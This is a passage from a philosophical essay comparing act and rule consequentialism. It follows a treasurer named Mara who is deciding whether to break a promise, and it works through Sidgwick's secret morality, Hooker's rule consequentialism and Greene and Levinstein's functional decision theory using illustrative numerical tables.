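It is unclear whether A or B is better for Ella, so the effect on Dev decides, and A beats B. B beats C for the same reason. But C is better for Ella than A by at least 8 units whether trust holds or fails. This outweighs Dev's loss of 2, so C beats A and the ranking is circular.

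Critics object that someone with such a ranking can be led into giving up value for nothing. Suppose an agent has A and will be offered three swaps in turn, first for a slightly spoiled version of A, then for B, then for C. She foresees that she would take C at the last offer, so at the second she would take B rather than go on to C. Her first choice is therefore between spoiled A and B, and she prefers spoiled A. She ends up with it even though she could have kept A by refusing every offer.

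Kollin and colleagues answer that the agent should first rule out any plan that is worse on every probability estimate than another she could carry out. This rules out both A and spoiled A, because C is better than either for the two people together on every estimate. She then uses bracketing to choose B over C. She avoids ending up with a worse version of something she could have had, although she passes over spoiled A, which ranks above B when she compares only those two. Kollin and colleagues are not confident that this is the best way to handle a series of choices, especially when an agent could gather information that would change whom she sets aside.

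For a single choice among A, B and C, Kollin and colleagues would permit all three. They also suggest that the ranking may be about which option to choose rather than which is better, in which case the meaning of "better" does not rule out a circular ranking. This is a reasonable defence of bracketing, but it is hard for an act consequentialist to accept. If Mara should send the money even though its results are not better than the garden's, the reason must lie partly in something other than results. They present bracketing as an alternative to orthodox consequentialism, and that seems right.

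### Is the resentment itself uncertain?

The calculations so far have treated the members' resentment as known, but how long it lasts depends on the norm that Mara might change. Suppose that 6 of the 15 units come in the first weeks and the other 9 over several years. If trust collapses, the members may soon stop caring what treasurers do, and the later 9 units will never occur. If the norm grows stronger, they may resent her for longer. The correction is small for this one breach. Even if a collapse eliminated all 9 units, the break-even chance would rise only from 3.5% to about 3.6%.

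Resentment of later breaches matters much more. The 400 came from 40 extra breaches that do 10 units of harm each. If those 10 units leave out people's feelings, and reactions to each breach add another 18, as they do for Mara's, a collapse does 1,120 units of harm and the break-even chance falls to 1.25%. If the members have stopped minding, the harm stays at 400. Mara can't tell which is closer to the truth, because the change that makes breaches common also makes people mind them less. With a chance of collapse between 1.5% and 3%, she should send the money if later breaches leave people indifferent and keep her promise if they don't.

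It is also unclear whether a stronger norm would reduce resentment, because there might be fewer broken promises but people would mind each one more. Suppose the club would otherwise see four broken promises in ten years, each causing 18 units of resentment, for a total of 72. With a stronger norm there might be only two. The total would fall to 60 if each caused 30 units, but rise to 80 if each caused 40. Anyone who agrees with Williams that these feelings don't count avoids this difficulty, but that is no reason to agree with him.

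The overlap between resentment and habits also causes trouble for bracketing. The present members will probably be the ones who live with whatever norm the club ends up with. If all the later effects fall on them, their total runs from −86 to −30, so the breach is clearly bad for them. Bottom-up bracketing then no longer allows Mara to set anyone aside, and it no longer supports sending the money.

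Kollin and colleagues allow for dividing a life into short episodes, so Mara could count the members' next few weeks and set aside their later years. But those later years also contain the 9 units of lasting resentment. Together with the habit effect, the resentment comes to between −49 and +7. Since that total could be negative or positive, she would have to set aside both. Sending the money would then be better by 23 units instead of 14. Mara would be ignoring a grudge she fully expects, because it falls in the same years as an effect she cannot judge.

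## Does secrecy remove the reasons to keep a norm?

Nearly every reason against sending the money to the clinic depends on somebody finding out. The members can't resent a breach they never hear of, Mara's daughter can't ask awkward questions about it, and nobody can copy it. Only Mara's guilt would remain, so an act consequentialist seems bound to advise her to send the money and keep quiet.

Suppose the 15 units of resentment and the 8 units of re-teaching arise only if the members find out, and Mara puts the chance of that at 10%. The expected losses fall to 1.5 and 0.8 units, while her guilt stays at 3. Sending the money is then better than planting the garden by 40 − 3 − 1.5 − 0.8 = 34.7 units, up from 14 when she acted openly. Members who discovered a cover-up would probably be angrier than if she had told them, but even if their resentment doubled to 30, sending the money would still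 be better by 33.2 units.

| Chance of discovery | Lead if resentment is 15 | Lead if discovery doubles it to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 37 |
| 10% | 34.7 | 33.2 |
| 30% | 30.1 | 25.6 |
| 60% | 23.2 | 14.2 |
| 100% | 14 | −1 |

With doubled resentment, hiding the breach is better than admitting it only while the chance of discovery is below about 60%.

Secrecy would also give Mara a clear verdict in favour of a breach. She had none about an open breach because she could only put the chance of a collapse of trust between 1% and 10%. If trust can collapse only after discovery, that chance falls to between 0.1% and 1%. The expected loss is then at most 4 units, and the secret breach's lead stays above 29. Even if a discovered cover-up were five times as likely to destroy trust as an open breach, the lead would be at least 13.

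### Exceptions that are harmless while they are rare

Sidgwick accepts this consequence with some discomfort. After discussing reformers who want to replace a rule, he asks when a utilitarian may make an exception to a rule he agrees is useful.

Some exceptions to a norm don't have to be secret. If someone asks a man how he voted in a secret ballot, a utilitarian may think it right for him to lie. Misleading the questioner is useful, and if people come to distrust all such answers, that helps keep ballots secret. These reasons hold for every voter, so the liar is following a more detailed rule, which he can want everybody to follow.

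Other exceptions do good only while few people make them. An army crossing a bridge might break it down, but a single traveller's crossing does not tend to destroy it. Likewise, Sidgwick thought that if nobody had children it would be the greatest crime a utilitarian could conceive of, but that it is permissible to choose celibacy because there is no danger that everyone will. He therefore modified Kant's demand that a person act only on principles he could want everyone to adopt, allowing the principle to include the belief that few others will do the same.

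In Smart and Williams, Smart applies this reasoning to a case from the American philosopher Richard Brandt. The wartime British government asks people to heat their homes to no more than 50°F. A French utilitarian living in England expects nearly everyone to comply, and concludes that he may keep his own home at 70°F. Smart agrees, provided the Frenchman can keep it secret.

Whether warm homes do more good than harm depends on how many there are. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 households would each gain 1 unit from a warm home, and that *n* warm homes do *n*²/20 units of damage to the war effort. Ten warm homes would produce 10 units of benefit and 5 of damage, which is the largest possible net gain. A thousand would produce 1,000 units of benefit and 50,000 of damage.

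If all the householders were utilitarians, each might hope to be one of the ten. Smart suggests each should roll dice and disobey only on, say, a long enough run of sixes. On these figures, the best probability of disobeying is just under 1%. He thinks that in practice this probability would be so small that people would do better to obey than to calculate it.

Sidgwick saw a difference between celibacy and lying. People want to marry whether or not they think celibacy is permissible, so society can openly permit celibacy. But people refrain from lying partly because they believe it is wrong. If everyone agreed that a person may lie whenever enough others are honest, that belief would weaken and people would become less honest. Mara's exception is like lying, because members who accepted it would soon stop expecting treasurers to keep their word.

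### Sidgwick's secret doctrine

Sidgwick concluded that the rightness of an act can depend on how many people will learn of it. He set out four possibilities, each requiring more secrecy or more selective teaching than ordinary morality allows. Two modern followers, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2013), in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, the Polish version of their paper *Secrecy in consequentialism*, illustrate each one:

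- It may be right to do something, and recommend it privately, but wrong to advocate it openly. If asking people to give away everything they can spare would put them off, it may be best to ask publicly for 10% of their income, while giving more oneself and telling a friend who could manage it to do the same.
- It may be right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. An officer trains a few carefully chosen people in harsh methods of questioning terrorists, and orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely.
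- It may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. A general spares a deserter with two small children, moves him behind the lines and has the records destroyed, because the army would fight worse if fathers knew they could desert.
- If an agent can expect perfect secrecy, it may be right to do what it would be wrong even to recommend in private. A surgeon kills a patient who would have come through a delicate operation, and uses the organs to save four others.

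De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that the surgeon would act rightly if secrecy were certain. They add that real doctors never have that certainty, and that the more often doctors acted like the surgeon, the more likely people would be to find out. They think it is probably best to tell doctors, even in private, never to consider doing so.

Sidgwick admitted that most people would reject the idea that secrecy can excuse a bad act, and he thought it does good for them to reject it. So a utilitarian who accepts the idea should keep fairly quiet about it, and the doctrine that some moral truths are best kept to a few "should itself be kept esoteric".

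He also thought it might be best for one person to do something and for others to blame him for it. People commonly believe that rebellion is sometimes necessary, but that governments should always resist it and punish the leaders because otherwise there would be too many unjustified rebellions. Smart similarly says that if the Frenchman is found out, people should condemn and punish him. By the same reasoning, Mara could be right to hide her breach, and the members could be right to be furious when they discover it.

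### What concealment costs

The figure of 33.2 leaves out the effort of hiding the breach. The members will notice that they have no garden, so Mara needs a story. If she told them that the ground was contaminated, they would pay for a soil test, move the summer party, and perhaps alarm a neighbour who grows vegetables next door. If all this came to 8 units, her lead would fall to 25.2. She would have to lie again whenever somebody asked a question, and each lie would give the members another chance to catch her. If concealment reduced her lead by more than 19.2 units, she would do better to act openly, still leaving habit effects aside.

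Sidgwick thought that concealment would usually do serious damage to the liar's own habit of telling the truth. He once had to choose whether to lie himself. *Sidgwick's Ethics* (Skelton 2025) describes how fellows of Trinity College, Cambridge, had to declare their belief in the Church of England's Thirty-Nine Articles, including the virgin birth. By 1869 Sidgwick could no longer do so honestly. He saw some benefit in having intelligent doubters in such posts, but decided that the harm of a dishonest declaration was greater, and resigned.

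People who want to break a norm also tend to underestimate the chance of discovery. This wouldn't matter much if the direct gain were 40, but it could if the gain were 20. Breaking the promise openly would then be 6 units worse than keeping it. Breaking it secretly, with resentment doubled if the breach is discovered, would be 13.2 units better if the chance of discovery were 10%, but 2 units worse if it were 50%. A treasurer who uses secrecy to justify a breach is therefore relying on an estimate that she is likely to get wrong. Over ten secret breaches, each with a separate 10% chance of discovery, the chance of at least one discovery is 65%.

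Finally, people can't disapprove of what they don't know about. Sidgwick gave this as a reason not to encourage anyone to think that secrecy excuses wrongdoing, because people are already inclined to hide what they do wrong. Mara may mean well, but if she hides her breach, the members can't object, and one who knows that the clinic is about to close can't correct her. Moore thought people judge such exceptions so poorly that they should never make them, and secrecy removes the best way to find out whether he was right about Mara.

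### The dispute over secret morality

In *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, Cholbi (2020) calls a moral theory esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it or use it in deciding what to do. Many philosophers think no correct moral theory could be esoteric.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), Kant proposed a test for political principles under which an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with publicity. The test allows some secrets. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would find nobody there, but they can openly defend the principle that police may keep such dates secret. Mara seems to fail a test of this kind. If she announced that treasurers may secretly redirect money whenever they think it would do more good, members would demand to see the accounts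 or stop contributing.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that defining morality as a code everyone can know can't settle whether secret acts are ever right. People would still have to ask what to do when secretly breaking the code would have the best results. Eggleston (*Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, 2013) agrees that the usual arguments for requiring a moral theory to be public fail.

Even so, de Lazari-Radek and Singer concede a good deal. They list five reasons for consequentialists to favour openness in most cases:

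- People trust one another more when they share a code.
- Open discussion exposes mistakes.
- Elites easily persuade themselves that their privileges are good for everyone.
- Adults have to teach morality to children, which they can hardly do in secret.
- Most people don't want others to deceive them about the principles they act on, and this matters to anyone who measures welfare by preferences.

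Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, objects to separating wrongness from blame. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had written in a 2014 book that someone who rightly breaks a useful rule in secret, but by bad luck is found out, should sometimes face a hostile public reaction, because people would otherwise conclude that the rule no longer holds. Hooker finds this violently at odds with the ordinary view that blame should depend on what a person has done to deserve it.

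Hooker concedes that the position is consistent. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), he explains that it follows from judging everything, including blame and punishment, by its results. He also admits that holding everyone to the same rules is less plausible if one person is vastly more intelligent than the rest.

In their reply, *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) say that real people aren't all of roughly similar intelligence either. But they concede Hooker's point about conscience. They had claimed that people should reproach themselves only when they have done wrong. Hooker imagined lying paralysed on his deathbed and realising that he had done far less good than he could have. Reproaching himself would help nobody and spoil his last days. Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept that he should think about something pleasanter. If so, we should also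 judge Mara's guilt by its effects, whether or not she was right to send the money.

Part of the disagreement is about what "wrong" means. Hooker considers a choice between two flavours of sorbet that affects nobody else. You have decisive reason to avoid the one you like less, but he thinks choosing it isn't morally wrong. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that it is slightly wrong, since it produces less pleasure, although it would be silly to criticise anybody for it. If they are right, Mara's secret breach can't be wrong when it has the best results, but if Hooker is right, it still could be.

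Williams objected that Sidgwick's position would give a few people the power to decide what was good for everyone else without telling them why. He therefore called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. In Smart and Williams, he argues that blame works only if the people who receive it think it fair, so those who blame others purely for the effects have to hide that they are doing so. A government run this way would have to manipulate its citizens, and would probably need coercion to stay in power.

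De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that secrecy is dangerous. They picture colonial administrators who consult one another but never the people they govern, and who come to believe that whatever suits the empire is best. But they deny that this makes the theory false, because a theory can be true even if it would be better for most people not to believe it. Williams left open whether his arguments show that utilitarianism is unacceptable or only that nobody ought to accept it.

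Anyone who argues publicly that moral teachers should sometimes mislead people gives his audience a reason to doubt what he teaches. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that Singer once held that people should give away everything they could spare, but in a debate proposed about 10% of income. After reading the paper on secrecy, Caplan concluded, rightly or wrongly, that Singer was almost certainly hiding his real view.

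### An act that nobody will ever discover

Mara can't be certain that nobody will discover what happened to the garden money, since the members walk past the empty plot every day. But suppose an elderly member with no family privately gives her some savings, makes her promise to spend them on roses for the club, and dies that night. Nobody else knows about the money or expects roses. The clinic would do 5 units more good with it, and Mara would feel 3 units of guilt about breaking her promise. If breaking it wouldn't affect her character, sending the money to the clinic is better by 2 units. If she would also feel no guilt, sending it would be better even if the clinic's advantage were tiny.

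On some preference accounts, the dead woman's wish still counts, and if frustrating it is a loss of 6 units, Mara should plant the roses. A hedonist would add nothing to the sum beyond Mara's own feelings and habits. Ross would say her promise binds her anyway.

It isn't absurd for a verdict to depend on whether other people find out. Sparing a deserter does no harm to discipline if nobody hears of it, and a great deal if everybody does. But critics also object that secrecy changes the verdict in the wrong direction. If a friend reads your diary, you don't think better of her for putting it back exactly where she found it. Concealment seems to make a wrong worse, or at least no better, but in Mara's calculation it removes most of the case against breaking her promise.

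Defenders of secrecy can explain this reaction. Most people who hide a breach are serving themselves, and many overrate their chances of getting away with it, so a good upbringing teaches us to distrust secrecy. We carry that distrust over to invented cases where the agent is generous and discovery is impossible. De Lazari-Radek and Singer even say it is a good thing if readers resist the argument.

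This explanation weakens the reaction as evidence against act consequentialism, but it doesn't support the theory, since we would expect people to distrust secrecy whether or not the theory was true. If someone is more confident that Mara owes the dead woman her roses than that only results matter, they have a good reason to reject act consequentialism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, after reflection, are more confident that we should do whatever has the best results, so they can reject the intuition about Mara without contradicting themselves.

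## How does this differ from judging acts by rules?

An act consequentialist who counts resentment, re-teaching and the force of example will keep most promises, usually from habit. A rule consequentialist recommends much the same habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) identifies where the two still disagree by separating three questions: what makes an act wrong, how people should decide what to do, and when blame and guilt are appropriate. A full rule consequentialist answers all three with rules that have good results, while most act consequentialists use such rules only to answer the second.

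### Hooker's formula

Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism is the most influential modern version. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes the formula from his book *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), which comes to this:

- An act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it.
- The best code is the one with the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it.
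- Value means well-being, with some priority for the worst off, minus all the costs of getting people to internalise the code.
- If several codes tie for best, the one closest to conventional morality decides.

Hooker chose "internalised" over "obeyed" because a code affects people in ways beyond the acts it leads to. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, he imagines teaching everyone to be perfectly impartial. People might then do whatever helped others most, but the only way to achieve this might be to weaken their love for family and friends until it matched their concern for strangers, leaving them caring only a little about anyone or anything.

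He takes "an overwhelming majority" to mean 90%. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, describe this figure as a compromise. It is high enough for the code to be a code for society as a whole, but it leaves some people who have not internalised the rules, so the code needs rules for dealing with them. Hooker and Fletcher admit that these considerations do not single out 90%.

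### What each theory counts

| Item | Act consequentialist | Hooker |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by breaking the promise | 40 units, from this one payment | What people would gain and lose if nearly everyone had learned that such breaches are allowed |
| Guilt and resentment | 18 units, in this club, given how its members grew up | The feelings people would have if they had grown up with the code |
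| Teaching | 8 units, for Mara's daughter and the volunteers | The cost of teaching the code to about 90% of every new generation |
| Example | The effect on those who hear of this breach | No separate entry, since the code already covers how people in general behave |

If the members felt no resentment, the act consequentialist's total for sending the money would rise from 14 to 29, before counting any habit effect. Hooker's verdict would stay the same, because it does not depend on how one club's members react.

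In the invented figures for Moore's argument, treasurers who trusted their own judgement lost 260 units more than they gained, so a code that allowed this would do harm even if teaching it took no resources. Moore would treat these figures as evidence that Mara has probably misjudged her case. For Hooker they help to settle whether her act is wrong, and it can be wrong even if she has found one of the rare justified exceptions. If each justified breach gained 100 units instead of 40, the permission would produce a net gain of 820 units and might belong in the code, provided that the combined losses from teaching it and from reduced trust were smaller than that.

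Secrecy also matters less on this view. The act consequentialist may advise Mara to give the dead woman's rose money to the clinic, because nobody will ever know. But a code that allowed people to break promises in such cases would leave the dying with nobody to rely on, so Hooker can say that Mara should plant the roses.

### Ten people overboard

In *Act and Rule Consequentialism*, Suikkanen (2024) discusses a case from Hooker's book. Ten people fall from a ship, and ten others on deck could each easily throw a lifejacket. One person on deck throws a jacket, then notices that the other nine are doing nothing.

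If everyone had internalised the rule "throw one lifejacket", all ten people in the water would survive. The rule is also easy to teach and undemanding. But when the others do nothing, someone who obeys it saves one person and leaves nine to drown. An act consequentialist takes the others' inaction as given and considers the effect of each further jacket. Each would save a life for a moment's effort, so the thrower should carry on until all ten people have one.

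Suikkanen uses the case to show where simple rule consequentialism seems to go wrong, and notes that the most plausible versions avoid this problem by including a rule to prevent disasters. Hooker and Fletcher add that neither this rule nor the rule about doing good for others limits what people must do to the share they would have if everyone helped. Hooker therefore also requires the thrower to keep going.

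The 90% figure helps him here, because even in the world he imagines, about one bystander in ten has not internalised the code. If the other nine threw one jacket each, somebody would drown. The rule "Keep throwing until everyone has one" would save that person and is barely harder to teach, so the better code would include it.

The theories do have different implications when helping requires a large sacrifice. Suppose there are no life jackets, and the only willing rescuer has to swim out separately for each of ten people. Each rescue does 500 units of good but burdens her with 10 units of exhaustion and danger. An act consequentialist would have her rescue all ten. Hooker requires people to make sacrifices that are significant over a whole life, but no more. If the limit were 60 units and she had made no sacrifices before, she could stop after six rescues, although four people would drown.

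Hooker deliberately leaves the limit vague because he thinks any precise figure would be too rigid. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers a woman who could save hundreds of children from blindness by giving her whole fortune to Oxfam. Hooker's theory apparently lets her keep it, and the reviewer doubts that this fits our considered view that people should sometimes give up their own projects for a greater good. Woollard (2022) takes up the same difficulty in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, asking whether the disaster rule can avoid being intolerably demanding without putting a counterintuitive limit on the duty to help.

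### A bad norm in force

Suppose employers in a town have always preferred members of one religion for responsible jobs. The school governors are choosing a head teacher, and the best candidate belongs to another religion. She would do 50 units more good than the runner-up, but 300 parents would each suffer 0.2 units of indignation at her appointment, 60 in all. An act consequentialist who counts every feeling and expects the appointment to change nobody's attitudes must favour the runner-up by 10 units.

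Hooker asks which code would be best for people who have not yet learned any prejudice. Suppose religious equality is worth 15 units to each person over a lifetime, and the burden of teaching it is 2 units for a child and 20 for a prejudiced adult. Teaching it would then produce a net gain of 13 units for each child and a net loss of 5 for each prejudiced adult. Hooker counts only the children, so the code includes equality, and the governors would act wrongly if they rejected the best candidate because of her religion, however many parents minded.

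He does not object to persuading the adults, and accepts that the benefits can far outweigh the burdens. But he thinks the burden of undoing past mistakes is irrelevant to which code is ideal.

This seems to me the clearest advantage of Hooker's theory. Act consequentialists can reach the same verdict only by pointing to long-term effects on attitudes or by finding a reason to leave out the parents' indignation. The earlier attempts to find such a reason all had awkward consequences. Hooker can accept that the indignation is unpleasant without letting it decide what is wrong.

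Existing attitudes can still affect Hooker's verdict through the disaster rule. If the appointment would set off a riot in which people died, the governors might have to choose the runner-up after all. The unprejudiced generation would also have to be brought up by prejudiced adults. If those adults struggle to teach what they do not believe, the burden of correcting the old norm has to be counted again. Hooker lists this among the newer objections that he does not try to answer in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*.

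### The charge of collapse

Critics have long argued that rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism. If the best code is the one with the best results, they say, its only rule should be to do the most good.

Hooker answers by considering what would happen if people internalised only that rule. They would calculate all the time, which is a bad way to make everyday decisions and would destroy trust. Making people impartial enough to follow the rule would also mean a loss of affection.

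A subtler version of the charge keeps the ordinary rules but adds exceptions. Whenever breaking a rule would do more good than keeping it, the critic proposes an exception for similar cases, and each exception seems to improve the code. In Mara's case, the exception would allow treasurers to redirect money when a clinic could do 40 units more good with it. With all these exceptions, the code permits exactly the acts that act consequentialists favour.

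Hooker replies that every exception makes the code harder to teach, as Kaplow and Shavell's model also implies, and that people would have little confidence in anyone whose rules had so many exceptions. The best code therefore leaves many cases without an exception. It includes one for preventing disasters, but this is much narrower than an exception for doing more good. Belinda's harvest would produce 1,001 units of good instead of 1,000, but it would not prevent a disaster, so Ted still has to help Ed.

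If the clinic would otherwise close and patients would die, Hooker would have Mara break her promise. If the clinic would only buy better chairs for the waiting room, she should plant the garden. A gain of 40 could be either of these or something in between, so that case is less clear. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks the practical gap is small, since act consequentialists also follow rules of thumb and drop them in emergencies. That seems right about most of what people do, but the theories disagree about the roses, the head teacher and the tired swimmer.

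If the theories do differ, rule consequentialists can seem incoherent, because they choose rules for the good they do and then obey them even when breaking them would do more good. Hooker answers that this would be incoherent only for someone whose overriding aim was to do the most good. He defends the theory on the grounds that it fits our firmest moral convictions better than its rivals and gives them an impartial justification. He describes Sue, whose basic wish is to act in ways that are impartially defensible. She thinks that acting on impartially justified rules is defensible and that rule consequentialism best explains which rules those are. She can therefore keep a promise without contradicting herself, even when breaking it would do more good.

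Suikkanen objects, following several other critics, that this shows only that Sue's motives are consistent. It doesn't explain what reason Mara has to plant the garden while patients go without treatment. Act consequentialists never have to answer that question, because for them a reason to keep a promise is always some good that keeping it would do.

### Blaming people for right acts

Hooker (2018), in *Moral Theory and its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action*, thinks that the link between wrongness and feelings like guilt distinguishes morality from etiquette, club rules and self-interest. On this view, people who do wrong without an excuse should feel guilty, and others may fittingly resent it. Someone who uses the wrong fork may deserve correction, but not indignation. Only wrong acts deserve blame, but an excuse can make a wrong act blameless. If somebody secretly drugs a woman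 and she then punches a stranger, she has acted wrongly but does not deserve blame.

Most act consequentialists judge whether to blame someone by the results of blaming them. Hooker objects that it could then be right to blame people for deciding in the way act consequentialists recommend, or even for doing the right thing.

One might try to restore the link by defining an act as wrong if and only if punishing the agent would have the best results. The philosopher Alastair Norcross makes two objections. First, it can sometimes do most good to punish a person who has done the most good, and so has done nothing wrong. Second, if two people do the same thing with the same intentions and results, their acts can't differ in rightness, yet it might be useful to punish only one of them. Hooker suggests instead that an act is wrong if and only if it would be best to punish, or at least blame, more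 or less any competent adult who did it. This answers Norcross's second objection, because both people now get the same verdict, and it is a form of rule consequentialism.

Sidgwick was prepared to separate wrongness from blame, so that it might be best for A to do an act and for B, C and D to condemn it. For example, suppose that if the members forgave Mara, later breaches by other people would do 20 units of harm, and that condemning her would prevent all of those breaches.

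| What happens | Direct gain | Guilt and re-teaching | Resentment | Later breaches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara sends the money and the members condemn her | +40 | −11 | −15 | 0 | +14 |
| Mara sends the money and the members forgive her | +40 | −11 | 0 | −20 | +9 |
| Mara plants the garden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sending the money is best whatever the members do, and if she sends it, the best thing they can do is condemn her. So if she sends it and they condemn her, everyone acts rightly.

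The sums are consistent, but it is harder to see how people could live by them. A footballer who stops a certain goal with his hand may think he did the best thing for his team and still accept the red card, and the referee doesn't need to be angry with him. Mara could accept a formal penalty, such as losing her post, in the same way. But resentment involves the belief that she did wrong. A member who had worked through the table would no longer believe that, and could only pretend to be angry.

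Sidgwick saw that a utilitarian onlooker "cannot really join in the disapproval", though he may think it best to leave other people's disapproval alone. Someone who can keep quiet can do this, but not a member whom the chair asks to speak at the meeting. Similarly, governments that punish rebels need the support of people who think the rebels are wicked, not just wrong about their chances of success, so the arrangement works only while most people reject the theory behind it.

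Mara would be in an uncomfortable position too. She could sincerely regret the members' distress, but she couldn't sincerely say she had been wrong, which is probably what they would want to hear.

Sidgwick did not think anyone should be content with this. He expected the conflict to vanish in a community of enlightened utilitarians, since everyone would judge by the same principles. Until then, he thought, a lasting clash of moral codes did such serious harm that a utilitarian would usually try to end it. The utilitarian might do so by defending the exception openly, but more often by getting everyone to keep the ordinary rule, because people who relax a rule have generally done so for their own convenience.

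Hooker's theory avoids the clash. If the code forbids what Mara did, she was wrong and the members may blame her sincerely. The drawback is that they may then blame her for doing the most good she could, and that she ought to have done less good.

### Acts without free rides

Many people turn to rule consequentialism to answer the question "What if everyone did that?" In *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides*, Greene and Levinstein (2020) think that rule consequentialism answers a different question. A woman who wonders whether to stay at home on election day is asking what would happen if people like her did so today, whereas the rule consequentialist's question is about what would happen if schools taught the next generation not to vote. They therefore still judge acts, but change how an agent works out what depends on her choice.

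They start from decision theory, the study of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what her act would bring about. Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that would be the best news. In their example, a gene protects people from kidney disease and also makes them likely to take vitamins, which do nothing for the kidneys. Good health is worth 10 units, illness is worth 1, and taking vitamins subtracts 1. If 60% of people who take vitamins have the gene, compared with 40% of people who don't take them, then taking them has an evidential value of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 0 = 5.4, and not taking them has a value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. Yet each person would be 1 unit better off not taking them, as causal decision theory implies.

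Greene and Levinstein prefer functional decision theory, on which the agent also considers how her choice is connected with the choices of people who reason as she does. Two calculators with the same program will show the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. Suppose a woman and her psychological twin, in separate rooms, must each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, they get $5 each. If neither does, they get $1 each. If only one does, that one gets nothing and the other gets $10. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, since she gets more that way whatever her twin does. But her twin will reason as she does, so they would end up with $1 each. Functional decision theory treats the two decisions as one and recommends cooperating.

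Their generalised act consequentialism combines this with an ordinary account of good results. Suppose 50 treasurers reason as Mara does and face the same choice this year. Each breach on its own is worth 14 units, but if there are more than 20, the newspapers will notice and the loss of trust will do 1,000 units of harm. An ordinary act consequentialist takes the other 49 decisions as given. Unless exactly 20 others break their promises, Mara's breach adds 14 units, so she should send the money. On the generalised view, she considers what happens if all 50 send it. The total is 700 − 1,000, or −300, so she concludes that they shouldn't all send it. If the treasurers could tell which 20 of them had most to gain, those 20 could send the money and the rest could keep their promises. Greene and Levinstein reason this way about a population that can support only a limited number of children.

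The view also handles the lifejacket case well. The nine idle bystanders evidently don't reason as the thrower does, so she treats their inaction as fixed and keeps throwing. The view also adapts quickly when circumstances change. A generation that grew up feeling free to take pebbles from a quiet beach may ruin it once crowds arrive, but an agent who reasons in Greene and Levinstein's way will stop taking them as soon as she learns about the crowds.

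What Mara should do depends on who counts as similar to her. If only 10 treasurers reason as she does, and no others are breaking promises, their breaches are worth 140 units and cause no scandal, so she should send the money. Greene and Levinstein let each theorist set the degree of similarity, partly by which verdicts seem right. They regard this as an advantage, because people who ask "What if everyone did that?" have different groups in mind. But they also criticise Hooker's 90% as arbitrary, and the degree of similarity is at least as open to that complaint, since changing it can move Mara's total from −300 to +140.

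They could reply that whether two people reason alike is a matter of fact, as it is with the twins. But then there may be very few people like Mara. Most treasurers who divert money do so for their own convenience, and a volunteer who spends the raffle takings on a bicycle has not reached that decision by reasoning as she did. If only real similarity counts, the theory will usually agree with ordinary act consequentialism about her. Counting everyone who breaks a promise about money as similar comes closer to what people mean by their question, but those people's choices no longer depend on hers in the way that one calculator's answer matches another's.
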